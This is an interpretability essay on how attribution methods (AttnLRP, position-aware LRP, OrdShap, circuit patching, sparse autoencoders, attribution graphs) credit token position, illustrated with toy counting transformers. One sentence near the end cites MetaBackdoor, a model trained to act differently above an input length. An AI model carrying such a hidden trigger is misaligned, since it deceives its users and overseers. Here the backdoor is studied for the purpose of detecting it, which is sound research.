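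Such a heatmap would also be easy to misread. Using a Llama 2 example with a question about Mount Everest, Achtibat and colleagues criticise CP-LRP for concentrating on the start token and highlighting irrelevant words. That criticism may well be fair there, but in this counter the start token supplies the value that the head outputs.

AttnLRP assigns the start token only half as much relevance as the other methods do. The other half goes to the attention weights, where the softmax rule multiplies it by attention scores of zero, so it never reaches a token. Achtibat and colleagues explain that a softmax over $N$ zeros still outputs $1/N$ for each, which they compare to a built-in bias that absorbs relevance. In the counter, the output they compare to a bias is $1/(n+1)$, the length signal.

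You et al. likewise describe even attention as default behaviour that doesn't reflect evidence from the input, and they argue that LRP is wrong to spread relevance over tokens in such cases. This is reasonable for a sentiment classifier, where a head may attend evenly because no token is relevant, but a transformer that counts can use even attention to measure length.

AttnLRP's relevance scores also change if we add 1 to every attention score, even though the attention weights and the head's output stay the same. The softmax rule now assigns a relevance of $0.10-0.2\times0.10=0.08$ to the start token's attention score and $-0.02$ to each apple's. Half of each amount goes to the key, and the halves that go to the query cancel out. The start token ends up with a relevance of 0.14 and each apple with −0.01.

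The negative sign is right, since more apples lower the output, but the size of the score is arbitrary. If the attention scores were all 5, each apple would get −0.05, which happens to match the effect of deleting it.

The counter has no positional encodings, so assigning relevance to them wouldn't fix any of this. Its signal comes from the softmax and, if the head runs at every token, the causal mask. Neither is an input that an attribution method could assign relevance to.

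### A counterexample that needs repair

Bakish and colleagues also argue that standard LRP can miss position completely when the encoding acts inside attention. Their third lemma rests on an example with two tokens and one causal attention layer that uses ALiBi. They set the query, key and value matrices to zero and give every token the same fixed value $b$. Token content then has no effect, and attention depends only on distance.

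At the second token, the distance terms are 1 for the first token and 0 for the second. Bakish and colleagues use these terms directly as attention weights, so the output is $1\cdot b+0\cdot b=b$. The standard rules give both tokens zero relevance. Bakish and colleagues conclude that this explanation is unfaithful, because the task depends entirely on position.

But attention applies a softmax first, which turns 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The output is then

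$$0.73\,b+0.27\,b=b,$$

and it would still be $b$ with any other weights that add up to 1. The output no longer depends on position, so scores of zero for both tokens are correct. (The example also adds the distance term where ALiBi subtracts it, but reversing the sign only swaps the two weights.)

Position can affect the output only if the tokens' values differ. Suppose token "a" has the value 1 and token "b" has the value 0. With the same weights, "a b" gives 0.73 and "b a" gives 0.27, so the order now changes the output. But the heatmap is no longer blank either, since CP-LRP gives "a" a relevance of 0.73 in "a b" and 0.27 in "b a".

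Some token relevance would be hard to avoid in any single layer with rotary encoding or ALiBi. These encodings don't change the value vectors, so the vectors can differ only if the tokens do, and then at least one token will normally get some relevance. A sound counterexample should therefore show that models can use position in different ways and still produce the same token scores, rather than aim for a blank heatmap.

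Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, provide such an example. They trained networks on three tasks with sequences of eight symbols. One task was to detect whether a sequence begins with a repeated symbol, another whether it has the same symbol twice in a row anywhere, and the third whether any symbol occurs more than once. The correct answers to these tasks differ when the repeated symbol moves:

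| Sequence | Begins with a repeat | Same symbol twice in a row | Any repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 1 1 3 4 5 6 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 2 1 3 4 5 6 7 | No | No | Yes |

Lu and Datta used Shapley values to explain the models' answers on sequences like the one in the first row. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that token is added to a subset of the others. The scores were identical for all three tasks, with equal credit for the first two symbols and none for the rest. The models were at least 98% accurate, so they must have been using order differently across the tasks, but the scores don't show this.

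Lu and Datta then scored the order of the symbols as well as the symbols themselves, shuffling positions the way ordinary Shapley values remove tokens. The positions of the first two symbols now received credit in the first two tasks but not in the third. Transformers and recurrent networks gave very similar results. Lu and Datta also prove that if a method never varies the order, the order scores zero and the token scores are the ordinary Shapley values.

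### Is one score per token enough?

Scoring only tokens is defensible. A user can change the words of a prompt but not the vector for position 5, so a separate score for that vector may not help much. The token scores also partly reflect position. In the repaired example, the relevance of "a" falls from 0.73 to 0.27 when it moves, which a reader can see by comparing the two heatmaps.

For some tasks, order matters so little that position scores would add hardly anything to token scores. Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *OrdShap*, rearranged the sentences of film reviews and found that a sentiment model's predictions barely changed. A user who wants to know which sentences made a review sound negative probably doesn't need a score for their positions.

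Besides replacing words in a prompt, users also insert, delete and move text, which changes positions. Lu and Datta found that BERT relied on the absolute position of the subject when choosing between singular and plural verbs. In one of their examples, adding "#" in front of a sentence caused an error, although the subject and verb had not changed. A high relevance score for the subject would have looked like evidence of good grammar, without showing that BERT also relied on the subject's position.

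Hill and colleagues describe a medical case in which the distinction could matter more. Their model reads a patient's tests and medications in order and predicts whether the hospital stay will last at least three days. For one patient it predicted a shorter stay, but rearranging the same events often reversed the prediction. A standard attribution method gave a bedside glucose test high relevance. When they separated the effect of the test itself from the effect of its position, most of its importance came from its place near the end of the sequence. A doctor who saw only the first score could easily conclude that the test itself mattered. This is a single case, however, and some rearrangements may produce histories that no real patient would have.

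They also give a toy example where every token scores zero even though the order matters a great deal. A player draws three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves, in that order. The player loses anything drawn before the bag, each hat drawn after it is worth 3, and gloves have value only as a left and right pair. The total is 0 whichever items one removes, so all the Shapley values are zero. If the bag came first, the total would be 9, but the Shapley values miss this because they measure only the effect of removing items.

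A token's score can reflect its position without showing how much position contributed. A score of 0.73 could come from a token with a value of 1 and an attention weight of 0.73, or from one with a value of 0.73 and an attention weight of 1. Moving the token might change the output in the first case and have no effect in the second.

Standard faithfulness tests may not expose the problem, because some of them also hold position fixed. Achtibat and colleagues replace embeddings with zeros in place, so the number of tokens stays the same. On the four-apple counter, replacing the start token reduces the output to 0, while replacing only the apples, one by one, leaves it at 0.20. The token-only heatmap would therefore get a perfect result. Deleting the apples one by one would instead raise the output to 0.25, 0.33, 0.50 and finally 1, even though the heatmap gives every apple a score of zero.

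## Relevance scores that include positional encodings

Bakish and colleagues propose position-aware LRP, which assigns relevance to positional encodings as well as to tokens. It keeps AttnLRP's rules for the tokens and adds rules for positional encodings applied as input vectors, rotations or distance penalties. It takes about as long as one backward pass and leaves the model unchanged.

### How the method assigns relevance

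Ordinary LRP traces relevance back to the token embeddings, while position-aware LRP traces it back to pairs, each made up of a token embedding and its positional inputs. Each token has one positional input if the model uses learned or sinusoidal encodings, because these enter the network only once. Rotary encoding and ALiBi act in every attention layer, so they give each token one positional input per layer.

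For an added encoding, the epsilon rule divides the relevance of the sum $z_i=e_i+p_i$ separately in each coordinate:

$$R(p_i)=\frac{p_i}{e_i+p_i+\varepsilon}\,R(z_i).$$

The token gets the rest. Here is the split for a vector with two coordinates:

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 3 | −1 | |
| Position vector | 1 | 2 | |
| Relevance of the sum | 2 | 1 | 3 |
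| Token's share | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Position's share | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The same rule applies to sinusoidal encodings, because the method treats their values as a fixed table of vectors and doesn't need to pass relevance through a sine or cosine.

Rotary encoding multiplies each query and key by a rotation matrix. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors, so the rotation takes half from the rotated query $\tilde q$ and half from the rotated key $\tilde k$. For the token at position $i$ in layer $\ell$,

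$$R(\text{rotation}_{i,\ell})=\tfrac12R(\tilde q_{i,\ell})+\tfrac12R(\tilde k_{i,\ell}).$$

ALiBi requires two splits. The first divides an attention score's relevance between the content term and the distance term, in proportion to their size. The second divides the distance term's share between the positions of the query and the key, by treating the distance $i-j$ as the sum of $i$ and $-j$. Suppose the token at position 100 attends to the one at position 97, and the distance term has a relevance of 1. The query's position gets $100/3$, or about 33.3, and the key's position gets $-97/3$, or about −32.3. (The published formula omits the minus sign, and without it the shares don't add up to 1.)

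These shares depend on where the numbering starts. If the first token were number 901 instead of 1, they would be about 333.3 and −332.3, even though the model's output would be the same because ALiBi uses only the distances between tokens. Bakish and colleagues tested their method on rotary and learned encodings but not on ALiBi, so this problem doesn't affect their results.

Finally, the method discards all negative values and adds up the rest:

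$$R_i=\sum_d\max\big(0,R(e_i)_d\big)+\sum_{\ell}\sum_d\max\big(0,R(p_{i,\ell})_d\big).$$

The heatmap therefore still has one score per token. To see the role of position, a reader needs a second heatmap that leaves out the first sum. Bakish and colleagues call this second heatmap "PE Only".

### Conservation and the fixed half

Discarding negative values breaks conservation. In the two-coordinate example, the token keeps 1.5 and the position keeps 2.5, so the final score is 4 although the incoming relevance was only 3. The argument for scoring added positional encodings began with the fact that token-only scores violate conservation, but the final heatmap violates it too.

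The rule for added encodings conserves relevance until this last step. For encodings inside attention, Bakish and colleagues offer a proof of conservation (Lemma 3.2). They argue that the relevance arriving at each layer equals the relevance passed down plus the amount the rotations absorb. Applied layer by layer, this means the output equals the tokens' relevance plus everything the rotations absorbed.

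The argument works only if the rotation's relevance is subtracted from what the tokens would otherwise receive. Suppose a rotated query has a relevance of 4. The rotation should get 2, which leaves 2 for the tokens. But Bakish and colleagues also say they use AttnLRP's rules for the tokens, and AttnLRP treats the rotation as a constant and passes on all 4. Adding the rotation's 2 would then bring the total to 6 instead of 4. The lemma and the description of the method seem to refer to different token scores.

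Another problem with the equal split is that the rotation gets half of the relevance whether or not it has any effect. At position 0, the rotation angle is zero and the query doesn't change, yet the rotation still gets half. The same applies to a head that ignores position by using only the slowest coordinates, as some of Golkar and colleagues' counting models did. If rotations of zero degrees were inserted into a model without a positional encoding, its outputs would stay the same, but half of the relevance of its queries and keys would be assigned to "position". Added encodings have this problem to a lesser degree, since a position vector of zero gets no relevance.

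### Results on text and images

Bakish and colleagues tested their heatmaps on text in two ways. The generation test starts from a masked text and restores the most relevant tokens first. The pruning test starts from the full text and masks the least relevant tokens first. In both, a good ranking should keep the output close to what the model gives for the full text. AU-MSE and AUAC are both areas under a curve. AU-MSE uses the squared difference between the outputs for the masked and full texts, so lower is better, and AUAC uses the model's performance, so higher is better.

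The table shows the AU-MSE scores. The first three models were fine-tuned to classify IMDB film reviews, and Llama 3 8B had no training on its tasks.

| Model and task | Test | AttnLRP | Position only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, reviews | Generation | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| | Pruning | 6.548 | 6.823 | 6.325 |
| Llama 2 7B quantized, reviews | Generation | 11.348 | 10.730 | 10.137 |
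| | Pruning | 10.067 | 10.774 | 9.685 |
| TinyLlama, reviews | Generation | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| | Pruning | 4.030 | 3.947 | 4.082 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | Generation | 66.399 | 61.014 | 61.285 |
| | Pruning | 68.856 | 63.141 | 63.424 |
| Llama 3 8B, next token | Generation | 41.704 | 40.538 | 40.474 |
| | Pruning | 42.003 | 40.800 | 40.735 |

The combined scores beat AttnLRP in nine of the ten rows, but by widely varying amounts. For Llama 2 7B, the error falls by 14.5% in the generation test and by 3.4% in the pruning test. For next-token prediction, it falls by about 3% in both. The exception is TinyLlama's pruning error, which is slightly worse than AttnLRP's, although Bakish and colleagues write that their method does better on every metric. They also report a 51.41% improvement for TinyLlama in the generation test, but that figure is for the position-only scores. The combined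 method's improvement is 39%.

The position-only scores do surprisingly well. On Llama 2 7B, their AUAC is 0.771 in both tests, compared with 0.779 and 0.777 for AttnLRP. On multiple choice, their error is slightly lower than that of the combined scores. Bakish and colleagues conclude that position carries a large part of the signal.

An ablation suggests that much of the improvement comes from how the method adds up relevance across layers, rather than from including positional encodings. When Bakish and colleagues removed the step that collects positive values separately from each layer, the results for Llama 2 7B got worse on all four measures. The two AUAC scores (0.759 and 0.758) and the pruning error (7.158) became worse than AttnLRP's, while the generation error (7.124) was still better. A version of AttnLRP that collected token relevance in the same way might improve too.

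For images, Bakish and colleagues masked patches in the DeiT models, which use learned encodings, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. Negative perturbation masks the least relevant patches first, so accuracy should stay high. Positive perturbation masks the most relevant ones first, so accuracy should drop quickly. These are the results when the heatmap explains the model's own prediction:

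| DeiT model | Negative, AttnLRP | Negative, combined | Positive, AttnLRP | Positive, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 52.185 | 54.970 | 10.784 | 9.918 |
| Small | 50.662 | 53.482 | 10.511 | 9.135 |
| Tiny | 43.832 | 50.126 | 2.796 | 3.579 |

Negative perturbation results improved for every model, whether the heatmap explained the predicted label or the correct one. Positive perturbation results were worse in three of the six comparisons, by at most 1.2 points. The new scores therefore seem better at finding patches that don't matter than at finding the few that matter most.

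The heatmaps also matched the outlines of objects better, with intersection over union rising by 1.3 to 3.1 points. Bakish and colleagues suggest that positional relevance captures whole objects, while AttnLRP picks out fragments. But a model may well recognise a bird from its beak alone, and then a heatmap that covers the whole bird would be less faithful than one that covers only the beak.

Perturbation tests are an imperfect standard because a method can do very well on them without matching the effects of single tokens. On long film reviews, You and colleagues compared how well different rankings separated relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. AttnLRP scored 6.36, while a ranking by the measured effect of removing each token scored only 3.14. These tests also hold position fixed, like those in the previous section.

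### Content inside the position scores

In rotary models, the position-only scores consist of relevance from the queries and keys, which depend on what the tokens are. If "excellent" draws attention in a film review because of its meaning, its key gets relevance, and half of that relevance goes to the rotation. This could explain why position-only scores rank words so well on reviews, where one would expect word choice to matter more than position.

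A simple control would collect the positive relevance of the queries and keys from each layer without assigning any of it to the rotation. If this control did as well as the position-only scores, the improvement would come from including queries and keys rather than from separating out position.

A better splitting rule might not solve the problem, because rotary encoding itself mixes content with position. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, write the contribution of one pair of coordinates to the score between a query at $i$ and a key at $j$ as

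$$\mu_q\,\mu_k\cos\big((j-i)\theta+\phi_k-\phi_q\big).$$

The lengths $\mu$ and the starting angles $\phi$ come from the content of the query and the key. If $\theta=1$ and the starting angles differ by 2 radians, the score is largest when the key is two tokens back. A different word could have a different starting angle, which would shift the preferred distance, so the preference for "two tokens back" comes from the word and the rotation together.

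Gopalakrishnan and colleagues removed the starting angles, so that content sets only the lengths and position sets only the angle, apart from an offset that is the same for all tokens. They trained models to find, for example, the letter three places to the left of "z" in a string. Accuracy averaged 95% with the new encoding and 11% with rotary encoding. Such models would make it easier to say what a position score means, but content and position are still multiplied, and splitting the product equally between them would remain a convention.

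In a rotary model, positional relevance has to pass through the softmax, which is also the least reliable part of AttnLRP. CP-LRP skips this step, and You and colleagues found that skipping it improved the scores most in the middle and later layers. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests another softmax rule, which conserves relevance by sharing it in proportion to the attention weights. Any change to the softmax rule would also change how much relevance reaches the rotations, so a model's "positional relevance" partly depends on the researcher's choice of rule.

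Position-aware LRP would change nothing for the four-apple counter from the previous section. Adding rotations wouldn't help either, because no relevance reaches the counter's queries and keys. If its attention scores were all 1 instead of 0, discarding negative values would erase the small negative relevance that AttnLRP gives each apple.

### Other ways to credit position

RoPE-LIME does not assign a relevance score to position, although its name refers to rotary encoding. Picov and Goru mask random sets of words or sentences and measure the probability that a small open model then assigns to the original answer. They fit a linear model to the results and use its coefficients as the relevance scores. The similarity measure based on rotary embeddings only determines each masked prompt's weight in the fit.

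On 50 questions with hand-labelled important words, RoPE-LIME reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for the earlier method gSMILE. But the two methods also used different models and different measures of the output, so the comparison doesn't show that the rotary distance helped.

Hill and colleagues' method, OrdShap, scores an input's own importance separately from that of its position. It shuffles the inputs and calculates each one's Shapley value at every position in the sequence. The average over all positions is the first score, and the slope of a line fitted across them is the second. This definition works for any model, whatever its positional encoding. But shuffling never changes the length of a list, and OrdShap replaces absent items instead of deleting them, so both scores would be zero for a counter that responds only to length.

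In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measure how much each position in the input, rather than each word, contributes to next-word predictions. They slide a ten-word window along a text one word at a time, so that each word appears once in each of the ten positions. For every window, they use gradients to calculate each position's contribution through a given layer, and then average over the words. In GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B, the resulting profiles had a correlation above 0.99 across texts, including one with its words scrambled.

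The profiles increasingly favour recent words in later layers. Part of this pattern is inevitable, because the model's prediction comes from the last position, and no other position can contribute by the final layer. By then the last position also contains information from earlier words, so a position's score in a late layer doesn't measure the relevance of the word there. The method describes a model's general behaviour and can't show how much position mattered for a particular answer.

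Changing the encoding directly is closer to a causal test. Rao (2026), in *Sensitivity-Positional Co-Localization in GQA Transformers*, doubled the base of the rotary frequencies in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B at a time and measured the change in loss. The effect was largest in layers 0 to 9, but Rao tested only some of the model's layers and estimated the rest by interpolation.

Doubling the base also disturbs long distances much more than short ones. In this model, it changes the angle between neighbouring tokens by at most about 0.02 radians in any pair of coordinates, while over 50 tokens the change can reach almost 1 radian. A counter that relies on nearby landmarks could therefore work almost as well after the change. Rao's result still suggests a refinement of position-aware LRP. If rotations matter most in early layers and the softmax rule is least accurate in later ones, summing positional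 relevance over all layers may add mostly noise. However, the evidence for these two conditions comes from different models.

Researchers can also change position numbers without changing the text. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) did this with a model trained to behave differently above a certain input length. They traced the change in behavior to relative positions rather than constant offsets or the physical length of the sequence.

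### A test on counting

Bakish and colleagues published their method at NeurIPS 2025. Their experiments don't include a counting task, and no independent replication or counting test seems to have appeared since.

In the nearest existing test, *TRACE* (Morais, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked five audio-language models yes-or-no questions about ten-second clips, such as whether a sound occurs more than a given number of times or comes before another. It silenced half-second windows to estimate their Shapley values, then compared these with the known times of the sounds. For 67–73% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, the relevant sounds still received more credit per second than the clip's average.

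Morais and colleagues conclude that models often find the right evidence and then misinterpret it. In counting, a heatmap can therefore highlight every bark in a clip even when the model's count is wrong. But the figures combine different kinds of question, and silencing a sound leaves the timing of all the others unchanged. The scores don't show whether a model used the number of barks or the time of the last one.

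A better test needs a model whose mechanism is already known. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* scores attribution methods on subject-verb agreement, where the annotations show which word should matter, but a model may rely on something else. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which researchers plant a known shortcut in the training data, verify that the model uses it, and check whether the attribution method ranks the shortcut's tokens near the top. A counting version of this test would use position as the shortcut.

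An experimenter could set the weights of three small counters by hand. The first attends equally to the start token and the apples, and so tallies apples. The second subtracts the start token's position number from the last token's. The third spreads its attention evenly and measures length without any encoding. All three answer 10 for a list of ten apples, but they respond differently when the list changes:

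| Change to the list | Tally | Position numbers | Even attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Replace one apple with a banana | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete one apple and renumber the rest | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Add 5 to every position number, including the start token's | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep the start token at 0 and number the apples 2, 4, ..., 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Interventions on single tokens would supply the reference values. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer and $x^{(i\to m)}$ the same input with token $i$ renumbered as $m$. The effect of token $i$'s position is then

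$$\Delta_i=f(x)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}f\big(x^{(i\to m)}\big).$$

Replacing the token with other words measures the effect of its identity in the same way. In the second counter, changing the last apple's position number from 10 to 12 makes the answer 12, while changing the fifth apple's position number has no effect. Only the start token and the last apple should therefore get credit for position in that counter, and no token should in the tally.

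The experimenter would then compare the scores from AttnLRP and position-aware LRP with both sets of effects. The experimenter should report the positional scores separately, with and without their negative values, alongside the query-and-key control described above. The shift by 5 is a useful extra check because changing one number at a time can't show that two changes cancel. A method whose scores change under this shift is responding to the numbering itself.

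Position-aware LRP would probably fail on the tally with rotary encoding. If this counter used slowly rotating coordinates, renumbering the positions would hardly change its answer, but the method would still assign the rotations half of the relevance that reached the queries and keys. The method is more likely to work with added encodings, especially if token and position use separate coordinates. Both methods would probably fail on the even-attention counter, because it has no encoding to receive relevance.

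Hand-set weights may make the test too easy, because trained models often mix tokens and positions in the same coordinates. A second round could use Chang and Bisk's models for counting modulo 10, which almost certainly rely on position. It could also use Lu and Datta's three tasks with repeated symbols, where a method that credits position correctly should produce a different explanation for each task.

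## Circuits, learned features and attribution graphs

Methods that attribute a model's output to its internal parts are more likely than heatmaps to show whether the model is counting apples or reading position, because the two involve different intermediate computations. Some of these methods score the connections between components, some split the model's activity into learned features, and some trace how features influence one another.

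### Adding up scores in a circuit search

To find a circuit, a researcher can apply activation patching to each connection in turn, replacing its value on a clean prompt with its value on a counterfactual prompt that has a different answer. But this takes a separate run for each of many connections. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues) counts connections separately at each token, which gives about 590,000 for a short sentence in GPT-2 Small and 26 million in Llama 3 8B.

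Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together, using a gradient. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$g\approx(z_u^*-z_u)\cdot\nabla_v M.$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean prompt and $z_u^*$ is its output on the counterfactual prompt. $M$ is usually the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one, and $\nabla_v M$ measures how quickly $M$ changes with the input to $v$. The formula gives one estimate for each token position, and most automatic searches add these estimates together.

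Suppose a text has two tokens and the model has two connections, A and B:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: change in activation | 2 | 1 | | |
| A: gradient | −2 | 3 | | |
| A: estimated effect | −4 | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| B: estimated effect | −1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

Ranked by the size of the sum, B comes first, although A has a larger effect at both positions.

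Counting could produce an extreme case of this. The small transformers that Grant and colleagues trained stop when the +1 values of the items and the −1 values of the responses sum to zero. If a head attends evenly to three items and three responses, setting an item's value to zero lowers the head's output, and setting a response's value to zero raises it by the same amount. The six effects sum to zero exactly when the model should stop, so a search that adds them could discard the connection that does the counting.

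Haklay and colleagues measured how much the cancellation matters in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, where the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They ranked the connections twice, once by summing absolute scores and once by letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions. The two lists of the top 1% of connections differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% for lists made using the same method on different samples of sentences. For the top 10%, the figures were 12.1% and 2.3%.

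The loss looks smaller in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues measured the 7–13% cancellation mentioned earlier. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on literal sequence copying. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the correct continuation was the target.

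These results are compatible because losing a tenth of the total can still change the order of many connections, especially those with middling scores. The copying task also allows little cancellation. Its counterfactual prompt replaces only the five repeated words, so the two prompts are identical before those words and every earlier position scores exactly zero.

### Searching position by position

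Haklay and colleagues propose an alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching, which keeps a separate score for each position. It also scores the connections between positions, which ordinary edge attribution patching doesn't separate. When a head at one token attends to an earlier one, the method replaces the query, key and value one at a time, recalculates the head's output each time and multiplies the change by the gradient.

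The method recalculates the softmax, so it can credit the parts that determine where a head attends. Suppose a head attends equally to two tokens with values 1 and 0, so it outputs 0.5. If the counterfactual key triples the first token's unnormalised weight, the attention becomes 0.75 and 0.25, and the output rises to 0.75. The method then credits the first token's key with the increase of 0.25, even though neither token's value has changed.

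Haklay and colleagues first tried this on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 41. These prompts all have the same number of tokens, so the scores at each position can be averaged across prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the position-aware circuits matched the full model about as well as ordinary circuits did, but with orders of magnitude fewer connections. Part of this reduction is automatic, because an ordinary circuit has to include a connection at every position even if the model needs it at only one.

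To handle prompts of different lengths, they use a "schema" that divides each prompt into labelled spans. "War" and "Black Plague" can then both fill the event span, although one has more tokens. The method adds up the scores within each span and averages the totals over the prompts. Besides the year task, they tested indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3 8B, and a gender-bias task in Llama 3 8B where the model must decide which profession a pronoun refers to. In every case, the position-aware circuits reproduced the full model's top answer at much smaller sizes.

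Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write the schemas itself, and they worked about as well as human-written ones when it also received a list of high-relevance tokens. Without that list, it put all four digits of the year in one span, while the human schema separated the first two from the last two. Using the single span made the smaller circuits less faithful.

Lists of variable length are hard to fit into a schema because every prompt must contain the same spans in the same order. For lists of three and nine apples, the easiest choice is a single span for the whole list, but the method adds up the scores inside a span, so the cancellation returns. Using separate spans for the first item, the last item and everything between them would reduce the cancellation, at least for models that carry a running count to the last item.

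The method needs a matching activation for every token, so the counterfactual prompt normally has the same length as the original. Replacing apples with bananas doesn't affect a head that attends evenly and measures only the length of the list, so all its connections score zero.

A clear difference between two circuits may not mean that the model uses two mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from prompts with common and rare words. The circuits contained noticeably different connections, but connections found only for one group of words also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core that most word groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. If short and long lists gave different circuits, a researcher would therefore have to test each circuit on lists of the other length before concluding that the model counts them differently.

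### Features for ranges of positions

Components such as attention heads often do several things at once. Sparse autoencoders try to separate these by rewriting a vector $x$ from the model's activity as a combination of learned directions:

$$f=\max(0,\,Wx+c),\qquad x\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i.$$

Each $f_i$ is the strength of one feature, and $d_i$ is its direction. Training penalises both the error in reconstructing $x$ and the total strength of the features, so only a few features are active at a time.

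GPT-2 Small is convenient for finding positional features because the input to its first layer is a token vector plus a learned position vector. A researcher can try every token at every position and measure how strongly each feature responds. Averaging a feature's strength over all tokens at each position shows whether it depends on position, and averaging over all positions for each token shows how it depends on the token.

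In one sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features, trained on texts of 128 tokens, only about 50 features were clearly positional. Most of these respond to a range of neighbouring positions, whatever the token is. Any given token activates a few strong features at every position, along with weaker positional features that change with its position. One would expect this fairly clean separation when the input is simply the sum of a token vector and a position vector. It may not hold in later layers, which combine token and position in more complicated ways.

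There are fewer positional features than positions because neighbouring position vectors are very similar, and the penalty on total strength discourages giving each one its own feature. The ten features that cover 150 character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku probably overlap for the same reason.

Beyond the 128th token, the autoencoder's reconstruction error becomes larger than that of a random vector of similar length. The positional features respond as if the token were much earlier in the text, and some token features become active on the wrong tokens, such as a feature for arrows like "->" that also responds to the fragment "leep" late in a text. The encoder never learned to separate the later position vectors from token directions, so it can encode a change in position as a change in meaning. Autoencoders trained on Pythia don't seem to have this problem, probably because rotary encoding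 adds no position vectors to the residual stream.

A dictionary trained on the model's input also can't contain positional information that the model computes later, and GPT-2 Small does compute some. Averaging its position vectors in groups of ten gives ten consecutive tokens the same vector, yet the model's predictions on simple copying prompts barely change, and one head in the fifth layer still attends almost exclusively to the previous token. Preventing some tokens from attending to their predecessor in the first four layers disrupts this head's pattern at those tokens. The head therefore seems to rely on information that earlier heads derive from the causal mask.

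### Why text-based labels miss position

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts in which it is most active and asking a person or a language model what those texts have in common. This works well for a feature that responds to arrows, but less well for one that responds to any token between positions 60 and 70. The top examples for that feature might highlight "river", "of" and "seven". The excerpts usually show only a few words on either side, so a labeller can't tell how far each token is from the start of the text. The labeller may then call the feature uninterpretable or, worse, find a theme in unrelated words.

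Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem when they looked for Haiku's character-count features. They averaged each feature's activity at every character count and kept the features with smooth profiles that varied strongly with the count. This method finds features that are hard to recognize from their top examples, but the researcher has to choose the quantity first. A feature that responds to the number of tokens since the last newline would also vary with the character count, so it is safer to plot each candidate against several quantities. For apples, these would include the count and the token index, measured on the mixed lists described earlier.

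### What fixed attention leaves out

Attribution graphs hold the attention weights fixed so that the influences between features can be summed. A feature's effect through a head is then the product of the feature's strength, the head's value transformation and a constant attention weight.

Kamath and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with another "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the attribution graph shows a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the answer. That connection is correct, but the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

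In positional counting, the step that a graph with fixed attention leaves out can be the whole computation. For the four-apple counter from the discussion of token scores, such a graph would show the start token contributing 0.20 to the output. This contribution is the length signal, but the graph treats it as a constant.

Other tools for analysing attention have the same limitation. *Progress on Attention* describes several that Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried at Anthropic. Sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention layers identify what information arrived but not why. Multi-token transcoders learn features that represent both what information moves and where it moves from and to, but they take the attention patterns from the original model and so don't explain them. They did reveal a group of features that help identify where a token stands in its sentence or clause.

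Jermyn and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the attention patterns themselves from matched pairs of query and key features. In almost every version, about a thousand features for continuing repeated text accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. The simplest features also matched the original patterns accurately only when many were active at once.

### Tracing attention to pairs of features

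Query-key attribution, the method that Kamath and colleagues developed, works from features that are already known. Suppose the residual stream at the query token contains features $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and at the key token features $g_j$ with strengths $b_j$. Apart from biases and reconstruction errors, the attention score before scaling is

$$\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\;f_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,g_j.$$

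Each term belongs to one pair of features. For example, if the matrix product for a pair is 0.5, a query feature with strength 2 and a key feature with strength 3 add 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Sorting the terms by size ranks the feature pairs by how much they contribute to the head's attention score for that token.

Kamath and colleagues also need to know which attention heads matter for each connection in the graph. If two features are many layers apart, information can travel between them through a huge number of different chains of heads. They therefore use features at every layer, so that each connection spans only one attention layer and they can calculate each head's share of it. The drawback is that they give up the linear treatment of the feed-forward layers that made the earlier graphs easier to interpret.

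In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunts' names instead. This is good evidence that the feature pairs affect attention, although they had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's heads in the experiment.

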